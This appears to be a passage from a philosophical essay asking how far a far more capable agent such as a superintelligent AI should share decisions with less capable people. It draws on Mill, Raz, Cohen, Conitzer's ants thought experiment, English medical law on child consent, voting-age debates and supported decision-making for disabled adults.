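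Buchanan also found it hard to imagine what a higher status could consist of, since morality already forbids sacrificing one person merely to benefit others. But most people think this prohibition has limits. If it were permissible to kill one innocent person to save a million others, a being that it was wrong to kill even for that purpose would have more protection than people do. So a higher status is conceivable, but it does not follow that greater intelligence confers it.

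A threshold that makes people equal to one another might not bind an agent as far above them in ability as they are above dogs. A shared threshold binds the more capable party only if it marks an ability that makes equal treatment appropriate. People and dogs, for example, are both capable of loyalty and play, but few people would conclude that dogs should have equal liberties.

Rawls's threshold does this better than the dogs' circle. People can understand a rule, keep it when they would gain by breaking it, and complain when somebody else breaks it. A far more capable agent could make agreements with people, and they could know whether it had kept them, as a shopkeeper can know whether a brilliant lawyer has paid her bill. Dogs can't make such agreements with people. So although the gap in intelligence between the agent and people might be as large as the one between people and dogs, it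 wouldn't have the same significance.

This reply weakens as the gap in capability becomes very large. If people could no longer tell what the agent had done, they could not hold it to an agreement about its actions. They would still have their sense of justice, so Rawls would still count them among those owed justice, and Buchanan could say that they remain accountable to each other. But the agent would have less reason to give them a vote on matters they couldn't follow than on matters they could.

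### A life led by the person who lives it

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill gives several reasons for letting people choose how to live, and some are weakened more than others when another agent is far more capable. One reason is that people differ. Even a coat won't fit a man, Mill says, unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. But a far more capable agent could judge what suits each person, as a good tailor measures a man for a coat, and then these differences would give people no reason to choose for themselves.

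Mill's other reasons don't depend on how a choice turns out. He thought people use judgement, self-control and moral feeling only when they make choices. Someone who let others choose for him might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way", but Mill asked what his comparative worth as a human being would be. He also thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his own day for machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, try legal cases and say prayers.

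Joseph Raz described a similar ideal in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in which an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrated the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit. The man has enough food and can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear, but he can decide nothing else, so he is not the author of his life.

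The zoo fails this test badly. Even if its keepers chose better for a person than she would have, she would not be leading her own life. The value of leading her own life therefore supports giving her a sphere of her own, and the man in the pit shows that this sphere has to include important matters, such as her work, friendships and religion. The ten-year-old with arthritis may enjoy choosing which arm the needle goes into, but a life with only such choices would be like life in the pit.

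Raz thought that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue something worthwhile. On his view, a more capable agent would not need to preserve a person's chance to ruin her life on worthless pursuits. But there are usually many good ways to live, and the agent would have no reason to impose the best one, if there is a best.

The same value gives people a weaker claim to vote on common affairs. If a woman votes in a referendum with a million other voters, and they all toss coins to decide, her vote will break a tie only about once in 1,250 referendums. It gives her hardly any say over the country's laws. Still, a fisherman whose town votes to close its harbour loses his way of life as surely as if someone had forbidden him to fish. So he has a good claim to be heard on the decision, and to have other worthwhile options if it goes against him. A village that wants to go on fishing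 together may have a claim to a sphere of its own.

### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, a socialist, defended a kind of conservatism in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He thought people have reason to keep valuable things even when they could replace them with somewhat better ones. A museum that melted down a good bronze statue to cast a slightly better one would lose something, even though the total value of its collection would increase. Cohen also valued some things just because they were his. He had used the same eraser since 1963 and would have hated to lose it, even if he could easily replace it.

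Cohen's bias towards what exists would give a far more capable agent a reason not to replace people with happier or cleverer beings, or a village's odd local festival with a superbly designed one. A large enough gain or a serious injustice could still justify a change. But without the bias, an agent that could always design something better would have a reason to replace almost everything.

Cohen's argument is mainly a reason to protect a distinctive way of life, rather than to share decisions with the people who live it. An agent could preserve a village without consulting the villagers, much as a museum preserves a painting, and might even overrule them to do so. If they wanted to demolish their old chapel and build a swimming pool, the argument would give the agent a reason to stop them.

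Some valuable things, however, exist only while the people involved make their own decisions. A parliament whose members debate and vote while someone else makes the laws is no longer a parliament. To preserve a real parliament, the agent would have to leave it some power. Cohen's argument can therefore support a right to decide for people who already govern themselves, but it gives no such claim to people who never have.

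### Goods that more capable lives lack

In *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (2015), the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that people who see childhood as mere preparation for adult life overlook what children do better than adults. Children tend to learn faster, imagine more freely and question things that adults take for granted. If good lives need these abilities, adults lose something by growing up, even though they become more capable overall.

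Human lives might contain goods that the life of a far more capable agent would lack. A football match is exciting because nobody knows who will win. An agent that could predict every goal would miss the suspense, as an adult does in a game of noughts and crosses. Two friends may enjoy working together on a problem that the agent could solve immediately. These goods depend on limited ability, so the agent could not secure them by making people more like itself.

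The agent could secure many of these goods without giving people power over anything important. Children can be carefree partly because someone else pays the rent, so this argument can count against giving them responsibility. It does support letting people make their own decisions within the activities themselves. If adults write the rules of a children's game, settle each dispute and prevent every mistake, the children are no longer really playing it. Similarly, the agent would have to let the friends solve their problem slowly, and perhaps get it wrong. But this doesn't give the children a say in where the family lives, or the friends a say in how the agent runs the economy.

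### What deference might cost the ants

Deference can also do harm, which has to be weighed against all these reasons. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who aim to do what ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts. The ants stand for people and the humans for a superintelligence. Conitzer assumes the humans follow their instructions and asks whether any instructions would be good. Seven fictional memoirs describe what might happen.

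| What the humans may do | What happens to the ants |
|---|---|
| They do tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. | The humans never study disease. Many colonies die, and no one knows why. |
| They act freely, but their satisfaction comes from killing anteaters. | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies so that they can spear them. Some ants get eaten first. |
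| They study the world in their spare time, but help the ants only in the old ways. | They identify a deadly fungus. Many colonies collapse anyway. |
| They tell the ants things but never intervene. | They can point out food and predators, but can't explain infection. |
| They act on what they have learned, but only in ways the ants recognise. | They lead infected ants away from the nest. They may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. |
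| They do anything except alter anthills and the ants' surroundings. | They guard the colonies against disease, meteorites and volcanoes. The ants can never live on another planet. |
| They do what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. | A council argues over theories of ant preferences, and has some ants flown at nearly the speed of light. |

Limiting the humans to actions that ants understand is disastrous here, because it rules out a cure that would save the colonies. Protecting the anthills sacrifices much less. It resembles giving the ants a sphere of their own and letting the humans act freely outside it. But a person with such a sphere can agree to change what is in it, while nobody can ask the ants whether they would accept a slightly different anthill in exchange for a new planet.

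The same difficulty is worse for the council. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want if they understood physics, since an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own opinion of what is good for them, as zookeepers do, and would no longer be deferring to them.

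It is much easier for people than for ants to accept help they don't understand. A patient who knows nothing about antibiotics can still agree to take one and tell whether it helped, so her doctor can defer to her without letting her die because she doesn't understand the drug. Conitzer allows that AI might be only somewhat more intelligent than people, in which case people could still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help. He finds it hard to be confident of this, because people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it.

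Deference clearly goes too far when it destroys what it was supposed to protect. A colony killed by a fungus no longer has a way of life, so the value of that way of life can't be a reason to withhold the antifungal. That value is, however, a reason for the humans to treat the nest and then leave it alone, instead of moving the ants to a laboratory where they would be even safer.

Guardians can always claim an emergency, as colonial powers often did. The emergency exception should therefore cover only disasters that the less capable party would recognise once they happened, and it should end when the danger does. Ants don't understand infection, but everything they do is directed at keeping the colony alive. They have shown no such interest in travelling near the speed of light, and they lose nothing they care about if the humans don't include them.

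### Capacities that decay without use

Deference also has a benefit that grows over time. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell warned that as machines do more of the work, people may lose the knowledge and skills needed to keep their civilisation going, which he called human enfeeblement. Rousse (2026) reports in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that Russell compared them to "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He thought preventing this would require both better technology and a culture that valued autonomy and ability.

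Rousse thinks people could lose their capacity to care about things, which he considers more basic than knowledge. He means a set of skills rather than a warm feeling, and he notes that drug cartels care about their business too. One skill is being open to things that turn out to matter. Another is finding words for a vague sense that something is wrong, as women did when they began to speak of "sexual harassment" and could organise against it. The skills also include committing oneself without knowing how things will turn out, and coordinating with others by making requests, keeping promises and repairing failures.

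All these skills need practice, and a helpful machine can take away people's chances to practise them. If it writes a woman's letter of complaint for her, she may never work out what she was complaining about. If it arranges everything between her and her neighbours, they never have to ask each other for favours or apologise for forgetting one. Rousse therefore wants designers to build systems that help people do these things themselves.

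His argument is philosophical, and he offers no measurements of such a decline. There is some evidence for the narrower loss of skill that worried Russell. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths that can become cancerous 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The two periods involved different patients, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The study also covers one visual skill over a few months, which is very different from the ability to care about anything.

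If Rousse is right, the decline could eventually affect people's standing too. Arneson imagines a species of mouse with human reasoning abilities that it never uses, because it wants only to do what mice do. He doubts that these unused abilities would give it the status of a person. Rawls would presumably disagree, since he counts undeveloped capacities. But people who had let an agent decide everything for generations might come to resemble the mouse, and the agent might then treat its past control as a reason to stay in control.

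The risk of enfeeblement is also a reason to share decisions about common affairs, which the value of leading one's own life supports only weakly. People can't practise compromise, public argument or holding officials to account by making decisions only about their own lives. Airlines keep pilots' skills fresh in simulators, and the more capable agent could similarly run practice parliaments and ignore their votes. But members who knew their votes would be ignored would have little reason to give anything up in a compromise, and the agent could hide this only by deceiving them. The practice works only if some of the decisions are real, so people would sometimes have to live with worse results than the agent could have given them.

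## Children and adults with cognitive disabilities: sharing by age, competence and support

Most countries have laws about sharing decisions with people whose judgement others consider weaker. The rules for children are based on the assumption that they will eventually catch up with the adults around them. Some adults with intellectual disabilities, dementia or severe mental illness never will, and under a United Nations treaty of 2006, governments are meant to help them decide instead of deciding for them.

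### Direction that fits the child

Two articles of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) divide decisions between adults and children. Under Article 5, parents may direct and guide a child in exercising her rights, but "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child," so their control should loosen as she becomes able to judge for herself. Article 12 entitles any child who can form a view to express it in all matters affecting her, and adults must give it "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child."

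Neither article lets the child decide. UNICEF Innocenti's *Growing with Rights* (2026), from the research office of the UN children's agency, describes a balance between helping children develop, protecting them and respecting their growing independence. According to UNICEF Innocenti, adults make decisions for a child until she can exercise a right herself or reaches a legal age for it. A newborn has a right to health but can't consent to surgery. A six-year-old needs help to stay safe in public, while a teenager can usually contribute to decisions about her rights or make those decisions herself.

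*General comment No. 12, The right of the child to be heard* (UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, 2009) sets out how governments should apply Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child. They should presume that a child can form views, instead of making her prove it. The Committee discourages age limits, and counts play, drawing and facial expressions as ways of expressing a view. A child needs to understand only enough of a matter to form her own view.

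How much a child's view counts depends on her maturity, which the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child defines as the capacity to express views "in a reasonable and independent manner." This gives adults a lot of discretion, because they may take a child's disagreement as a sign that she is being unreasonable. Adults also influence the maturity they are judging, since the Committee notes that a child's capacities depend on information, experience and support as well as age. A ten-year-old whose doctors have explained her arthritis to her since she was five will probably seem more mature than one who has always waited outside during appointments.

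### Consultation that changes nothing

In *'Voice' is not enough* (2007), Laura Lundy argued that phrases such as "pupil voice" understate what Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires. A school could collect its pupils' opinions in a questionnaire and never read the answers. Lundy proposed four conditions: space, voice, audience and influence. The European Commission's *Lundy model of participation* (2022) points out that these conditions occur in order, so a consultation can fail at any stage.

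Space is a safe opportunity to form and express a view. The girl with arthritis doesn't have one if the doctor asks what she thinks while a nurse is already setting up the drip. Voice is the help she needs to express herself, such as pictures of both treatments. An audience is someone who can act on what she says. A hospital play worker might learn about her fear of needles but have no way to tell the doctor. Influence means that the people deciding take her view seriously and act on it where appropriate.

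A hospital could decide on the drip first and still meet the first three conditions. Requiring "due weight" doesn't rule this out, because the girl's view, like the trainee's vote beside the specialist's, could have some weight every time but never enough to change the decision. One decision can't show whether this is happening, but if doctors wrote down their provisional choice before asking each child, the hospital could count over many cases how often the child's answer changed it.

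Having to explain the decision to the child also helps. Slaw's *Meaningful Participation of Children and Youth in Justice* (2026) mentions judges who write their decisions as letters to the child, describing her views and how they considered them. The judge can still reject what the child wants, but he needs a reason he is willing to give her.

Children have fewer ways to influence decisions about children in general. Lundy (2021) knew of only one legal duty in Northern Ireland to consult children as a group, which covered school policies on discipline and bullying (*Promoting child and youth engagement in Northern Ireland*). The UN Committee notes that the drafters of Article 12 limited it to matters "affecting the child" to make clear that they intended no general political mandate.

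The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urges governments to avoid tokenistic consultation. But in the Child Friendly Governance interview *Laura Lundy on child participation with a purpose*, Lundy defends tokenism as better than no participation. She may be right where an empty consultation gives children a chance to complain that nobody listened. But such a consultation could also teach them that speaking up is pointless, and adults might then take their silence for agreement.

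### Consent without a veto

English medical law gives some children a right to consent to treatment as well as a right to be heard. In 1980, the British government advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. The House of Lords rejected her claim by three votes to two in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985).

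CASCAIDr's *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (2017) summarises the principle that parents have rights over a child only as long as she needs them for her protection, and that those rights give way once she has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind. Doctors now call such a child "Gillick competent". The test applies to one decision at a time, so a girl of 13 may be competent to accept a vaccination but not heart surgery.

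Many lawyers thought this gave a competent child the same power over her treatment as an adult, but the Court of Appeal held otherwise in two later cases. In *Re R* (1991), a 15-year-old girl with an intermittent psychotic illness refused antipsychotic drugs when she was lucid. The court found that her understanding fluctuated too much for her to be competent. Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, added that the court could have overruled her even if she had been. He compared consent to a key that unlocks treatment. The child has one key and her parents have another, and a doctor needs only one.

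In *Re W* (1992), a 16-year-old with anorexia refused to move to a specialist unit. A 1969 statute makes consent to treatment by someone aged 16 or 17 as effective as an adult's, but the court held that this doesn't apply to refusal, and it authorised the move. Donaldson regretted having earlier compared consent to a key, because a key can also lock a door. He now compared it to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from lawsuits. The doctor needs consent from only one source, which may be the child, her parents or the court.

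A competent child can therefore make treatment lawful by agreeing to it, but can't always prevent it by refusing. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2021 that courts can overrule a refusal, when it considered two Jehovah's Witnesses, aged 16 and 17, who had refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. It is less clear whether parents alone may overrule a competent child, so doctors usually take serious disputes to a judge.

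### Whether the difference between yes and no makes sense

The philosopher John Harris (2003), in *Consent and End of Life Decisions*, thought it absurd that someone could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. To accept an operation competently, a child has to understand what will happen without it, so she also understands what refusing it would mean.

In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock offer a possible answer by arguing that the standard of competence should rise with the risk of the choice. When a doctor recommends an appendix operation, wrongly agreeing to it usually harms a patient much less than wrongly refusing it, so she needs to show better judgement before others accept her refusal. But this supports distinguishing choices by their risk, not by whether the patient consents or refuses. A 16-year-old who refuses acne pills risks very little,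 while one who agrees to donate a kidney risks a lot. Donaldson himself thought that the 1969 statute did not cover organ donation.

Another defence is that when a child agrees, two people have reached the same conclusion. Suppose a doctor is right about treatment 90% of the time, a competent girl of 15 is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she agrees with him, the odds that treatment is right are 36 to 1 (9 × 4). If she refuses, the odds still favour treatment by 9 to 4. On these figures, treating her would be reasonable either way.

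But the same calculation applies to a man of forty who is right 80% of the time, and English law lets him refuse treatment. In *Re T*, also decided in 1992, Donaldson said an adult with capacity may refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for no reason. So an adult's right to refuse can't depend on accuracy, and a defence of overruling children has to rely on some other difference between a competent child and a competent adult.

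The obvious difference is that the child will soon be an adult. In *Re E*, a boy of 15 with leukaemia refused transfusions because he was a Jehovah's Witness. A judge overruled him, and the transfusions kept him alive until he was 18, when he refused them again and died. Supporters of the ruling can say it let him make the decision as an adult. He could have replied that his decision was the same after more than two years of treatment he thought sinful.

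The judge in *Re E* found that the boy did not fully grasp how he would die. In *Re L* (1998), a 14-year-old Jehovah's Witness with severe burns also refused blood. Her doctors, perhaps out of kindness, had not told her what dying of her injuries would be like, and the judge treated her ignorance as a reason to find her incompetent. If the more capable party controls the information and also requires the other to be well informed, it can always find the other incompetent.

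In *Transitional Paternalism* (2015), Neil Manson explains the rule by arguing that parents and child share the power to consent during the years when it passes from them to her. Either can permit treatment, so neither can block it by refusing. This explanation doesn't assume that children are worse at refusing than at agreeing. It also shows what Gillick gained for children. A girl's consent rarely changes what her doctor recommends, but it lets her accept the recommendation when her parents object.

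Manson's arrangement is much easier to accept because it ends at 18. If the transition never ended, one party could always accept the other's proposals but never refuse them. Anyone modelling a permanent relationship on English medical law would need a different reason for withholding the veto.

### What studies of competence have measured

Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell (1982), in *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, tested 96 people, 24 each at ages 9, 14, 18 and 21. They described imaginary patients with diabetes, epilepsy, depression or bedwetting, and asked what each patient should do and why. The 14-year-olds generally did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well, but mostly made sensible choices.

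The study doesn't fully support the claim that 14-year-olds decide as well as adults, though people still cite it as evidence. With 24 people in each group, a comparison would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more often than not. The participants were also healthy and choosing for someone else, so they didn't have to decide while in pain or with worried parents in the room.

Irma Hein and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, studied 161 Dutch patients aged 6 to 18 whom doctors had invited to join real medical studies. They gave each child a structured interview about the study, and experts watched the recordings and judged whether the child was competent to consent. The experts generally judged children competent from the age of 11.2 years, but not at 9.6 or younger. The best single cut-off was 10.4 years, though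 it misclassified some children. Hein and her colleagues later recommended asking for both the child's and the parents' consent from the age of 12.

The cut-off depends on how the experts defined competence and on the decision being about taking part in research, which a child could usually refuse without harm. It might be higher for a dangerous operation. A child's experience matters too. For *Children as Partners with Adults in Their Medical Care* (2006), Priscilla Alderson, Katy Sutcliffe and Katherine Curtis interviewed 24 children aged 3 to 12 who had diabetes, and found that some very young ones understood their illness and helped to manage it. Healthy nine-year-olds answering questions about an imaginary diabetic don't have that experience.

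More recent studies separate reasoning from self-control. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Grace Icenogle and colleagues, 2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Abilities such as working memory reached adult levels at about 16, but restraint and resistance to sensation-seeking kept developing past 18. *A Canonical Trajectory of Executive Function Maturation from Adolescence to Adulthood* (Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2023) combined tests of planning, attention and self-control from more than 10,000 people aged 8 to 35. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15 and levelled off between 18 and 20.

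A 16-year-old may decide as well as an adult when she has time and someone to explain the options, but worse when she is frightened or her friends are watching. Adults judging her competence should therefore consider how they are asking her as well as her age. Studies of adolescent decision-making can't measure how much a scar or a sin should matter to her. Two people may understand a transfusion equally well and still disagree about whether to have it.

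### Childhood as a condition to outgrow

Tamar Schapiro's *What Is a Child?* (1999) draws on Kant to argue that paternalism towards children is acceptable because a young child doesn't yet have a settled point of view from which to decide which of her desires to act on, so she can't fully speak for herself. An adult does have one, much as a country with a constitution has a recognised way to settle disputes. Poor judgement alone doesn't explain why paternalism towards children is acceptable, because adults make bad choices too.

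Schapiro calls childhood a predicament because the child needs a will of her own to escape from it, and nobody else can form one for her. She makes progress partly by playing, because pretending to be a doctor or a pirate lets her try out ways of being someone. Adults may decide for her in the meantime, but they must not prolong her dependence and should let her govern the areas of life where she already can.

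This suggests that even a very wide gap in capability would not put adults back in the child's position. Schapiro asks whether the child has a point of view of her own, not how she compares with whoever is looking after her. An adult who has one would not lose it when a much better judge arrived, however many of her decisions the judge could improve. The judge might claim that her values are as disorganised as a toddler's, but it would have to show this, and making better predictions about other things would not be enough.

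In *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, Joel Feinberg (1980) argued that adults hold some rights in trust for a child until she can use them, and that they can violate those rights before then. A girl of six is too young to choose a career, but if her parents never let her learn to read, they have already made much of that choice for her. Feinberg discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school at about 14. He worried that so little schooling would leave the children unprepared for any life except an Amish one.

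In *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003), Claudia Mills objected that no one can keep every option open. A child who tries twenty instruments may never play one well enough to become a musician. Feinberg's right to an open future is more plausible as a limit on closing off major ways of life than as a demand for as many options as possible.

Both theories depend on the child becoming an adult. Parents can tell a child that she will understand their decisions one day, and as an adult she can tell them if they were wrong. A less capable party that will never catch up will never be able to judge its guardian's decisions in this way. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has compared a benevolent AI to a mother, but a mother normally expects her baby to grow up. A permanent guardian would still have reason to avoid irreversible decisions, but it could not justify its control as preparation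 for the other's independence.

### A fixed age for voting

A doctor can assess each patient's competence individually, but a government that tested the competence of tens of millions of voters would have far too much power over who could remove it. Countries set a fixed voting age instead. In the United Kingdom, people can vote at 16 for the Scottish and Welsh parliaments and in local elections in Scotland and Wales. They must be 18 to vote for the UK Parliament, in English local elections and in all elections in Northern Ireland (Mata, *What is the current UK voting age?*).

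The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) describes a bill that would lower the voting age to 16 for all UK elections and let people register from 14. The Cambridge Town Owl's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026) reports that the bill had passed the Commons by mid-September 2026, when the Lords first debated it. Peers were still considering amendments on 24 November, according to BOVF's *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026), from a forum for British voters abroad. The voting age for general elections was therefore still 18.

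Keir Starmer argued as prime minister that 16-year-olds can pay taxes and so should have a say in how the government spends them. The same argument would give a say to a ten-year-old, who pays tax when she buys a toy. The Conservative James Cleverly replied that people become adults at 18 and should gain citizens' rights then. Llewelyn's *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* quotes Lord Udny-Lister's objection that the bill would let people vote at 16 but not stand for election. That isn't obviously inconsistent, because a member of parliament has far more power than a voter.

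UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a proposal to replace 16 with 17 as the voting age. Its sponsors wanted to know why the government chose 16, a question they could have asked about any age. UNICEF Innocenti accepts that age is never an adequate measure of capacity, but considers fixed limits necessary in some contexts. Still, the great advantage of a fixed age over Brennan's exam is that no one has to judge the voter's competence.

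Some evidence supports a voting age of 16. Voting is usually a slow, private decision, and 16-year-olds seem to reason about as well as adults when making decisions of that kind. In *Voting at 16*, Markus Wagner, David Johann and Sylvia Kritzinger (2012) studied Austria, which lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007. They found that voters under 18 were less likely to want to vote, but chose parties that matched their own views about as well as older voters did. In *Votes-at-16 in Scotland 2014–2021*, Jan Eichhorn and Christine Huebner (2023) found that Scots who could first vote at 16 were still voting more in their early twenties than those who had to wait until 18. They did not find the same lasting difference in other kinds of political activity.

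If the bill passes, a girl of 17 will be able to help choose a government, but a judge will still be able to overrule her refusal of a blood transfusion. Her vote will almost never change the result, whereas refusing the transfusion might kill her, so a society can accept a lower standard of judgement when someone has a small share in a large decision than when she has complete control of a dangerous one.

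The UK doesn't test the competence of adult voters either. In 2006, Parliament abolished the rule that a person's mental state could disqualify them from voting. A 40-year-old man with a severe intellectual disability may therefore vote if he can express a choice, and no one may choose for him. A brilliant 15-year-old girl may not vote, even though he may never be able to reason as well as she does, so his right can't depend on his having developed further than she has.

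### From substitute to supported decisions

Adults with cognitive disabilities have often had far less power over their lives than other adults. Under traditional guardianship, a court could decide that someone lacked capacity and let another person manage that person's money, medical treatment and home. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to provide any support disabled people need to exercise that capacity.

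Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and use them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. Mental capacity is the ability to make decisions, which varies between people and from day to day. In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the committee that oversees the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities held that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity. It told governments to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making, in which the disabled person decides with help.

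Suppose a man with Down's syndrome wants to rent a flat near his job. A guardian might decide that he is safer at home and refuse to sign the lease. A supporter would go through the lease with him in plain language, help him work out how much money he would have left for food, and perhaps visit the flat with him at night. He would then decide whether to sign. The supporter could tell him if they thought he was making a mistake, but would have no power to stop him.

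This is a bigger change than Gillick made for children. A child must show enough understanding before her decision counts, but the Committee rejects any such test for disabled adults. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the Committee asks for the "best interpretation" of their will and preferences instead of a judgement about their best interests.

Someone still has to make that interpretation. In the studies described earlier, relatives who tried to predict patients' choices were right only 68% of the time, even though those patients had once been able to explain themselves. Critics object that deciding for someone on this basis is substitute decision-making under a new name. But the standard does change what counts as a mistake. A guardian who moves a woman to a safer home that she hates may have served her best interests as he sees them, but under this standard he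 has made a mistake because he didn't follow her will.

A harder objection concerns people whose present wishes would seriously harm them. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues (2015) argued in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* that banning all involuntary treatment could lead people with severe mental illness to lose their health, liberty or lives. In *"Capacity", "Best Interests", "Will and Preferences"*, George Szmukler (2019) suggests a way to keep some of the Committee's approach by distinguishing a person's will, meaning her lasting commitments, from her preferences at the moment. If a woman who has always loved her children suddenly believes they are impostors and wants to leave them, others may act on her will rather than that preference. But this lets a helper decide which of her wishes are really hers.

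### A helper as a prosthesis for thinking

In *Thinking about the Good* (2009), Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers defend help with reasoning and communicating as part of the disabled person's own thinking. They compare a helper to an artificial leg, which does part of the work of walking even though the person wearing it is the one who walks. A helper can similarly do part of the reasoning or communicating, and the resulting idea of a good life can still belong to the person she helps.

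Suppose a woman with a severe intellectual disability can't describe the life she wants. Her sister notices that she leaves noisy parties, eats more at a small table and relaxes beside the canal. The sister guesses that she values quiet and arranges trial stays in two homes, one quiet and one busy. If the woman sleeps badly in the quiet home and keeps looking for company, the sister has to change her guess. The sister makes the plan because the woman can't, but the woman's reactions determine whether it is kept.

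Francis and Silvers point out that nobody forms an idea of the good entirely alone, since parents, friends and books all contribute. Rawls's threshold for moral personality includes the capacity to form a view of one's own good. If Francis and Silvers are right, some people whom his theory seems to leave out could meet that part of the threshold with help. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka extend this idea of dependent agency, exercised through trusted others, to domesticated animals.

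Unlike an artificial leg, though, a helper has wishes of her own. In the early 1990s, many people believed that non-speaking autistic people could type fluent messages if a facilitator supported their hand. In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested 12 such people with nine facilitators. They sometimes showed the typist and the facilitator different pictures, and neither could see the other's. No one typed the correct name of a picture that the facilitator hadn't seen, and some typed the name of the picture that only the facilitator had seen.

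The facilitators appear to have been sincere, so good intentions are not enough to prevent a helper from taking over. Wheeler's method resembles the blind tests that trainers use with detection dogs. It works only when someone else knows the right answer, and no researcher knows in advance whether the woman by the canal would rather live quietly. The next best check is to have a second helper interpret her reactions independently, and to see whether a plan changes when she protests. Others have good reason to be suspicious if a helper's interpretations always suit the helper.

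### How Ireland shares decisions with disabled adults

Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 came into force on 26 April 2023. It replaced wardship, which was based on a Victorian lunacy statute and let a court take over nearly every decision in an adult's life. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice doesn't count as evidence that they lack it. Assessors must consider one decision at a time and ask whether the person can understand the information, remember it long enough to make the decision, weigh it and communicate a choice. Adults who need help can have one of three arrangements.

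| Arrangement | Who decides | What the helper may do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making assistant | The person | Collect and explain information, and help the person express a decision and carry it out |
| Co-decision-maker | The person and the helper jointly | Refuse to go along with the person's wishes only if serious harm to the person or someone else is reasonably foreseeable |
| Decision-making representative | The representative, on matters that a court specifies | Decide, but follow the person's will and preferences as far as practicable |

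The adult chooses her assistant or co-decision-maker. A co-decision-maker can veto her decisions only to prevent serious harm, so she comes close to having the final word. English courts have a similar power to overrule a competent 16-year-old, but the adult has chosen who may overrule her and can end the arrangement.

A court appoints the representative and may do so against the person's wishes. The Irish law therefore keeps a test of mental capacity and a substitute who can decide, both of which *General Comment No. 1* calls on states to abolish. When Ireland ratified the convention in 2018, it declared that it understood Article 12 to allow substitute decisions in appropriate circumstances. In the first years, courts appointed far more representatives than people registered co-decision-makers, partly because many wards of court were moving to the new system. Helping someone decide takes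 much longer than deciding for them, so a family or nursing home that is short of time has a reason to prefer a representative.

### What trials and reviews have found

In *Supported Decision-Making*, Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell (2013) asked whether helping disabled people make their own decisions was a workable alternative to guardianship. They found almost no evidence about how supporters and disabled people reach decisions. *Delivering Decision Making Support to People with Cognitive Disability*, by Christine Bigby and colleagues (2017), reviewed Australian pilot schemes. Participants often reported more confidence and more control over their lives, but the schemes were small and had trouble finding supporters for isolated people, and most participants had volunteered.

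The best randomised evidence comes from psychiatry. In a joint crisis plan, a patient who is well agrees with her doctors on how they should treat her if she becomes ill again. In *Effect of Joint Crisis Plans on Use of Compulsory Treatment in Psychiatry* (2004), Claire Henderson and colleagues randomly assigned 160 people with psychosis or bipolar disorder to make such a plan or to receive ordinary care. Over the next 15 months, hospitals admitted or treated 13% of the plan group against their will, compared with 27% of the ordinary-care group.

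Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical Outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment for People with Psychosis*, repeated the experiment with 569 people. The difference nearly disappeared, as 18% of those offered a plan were compulsorily admitted, compared with 20% of the others. For *Barriers to Shared Decision Making in Mental Health Care*, Simone Farrelly and colleagues (2016) interviewed participants and staff about the reasons. Some clinicians thought they already shared decisions and treated the planning meeting as a formality. In Lundy's terms, these patients had a space and a voice but often lacked an audience.

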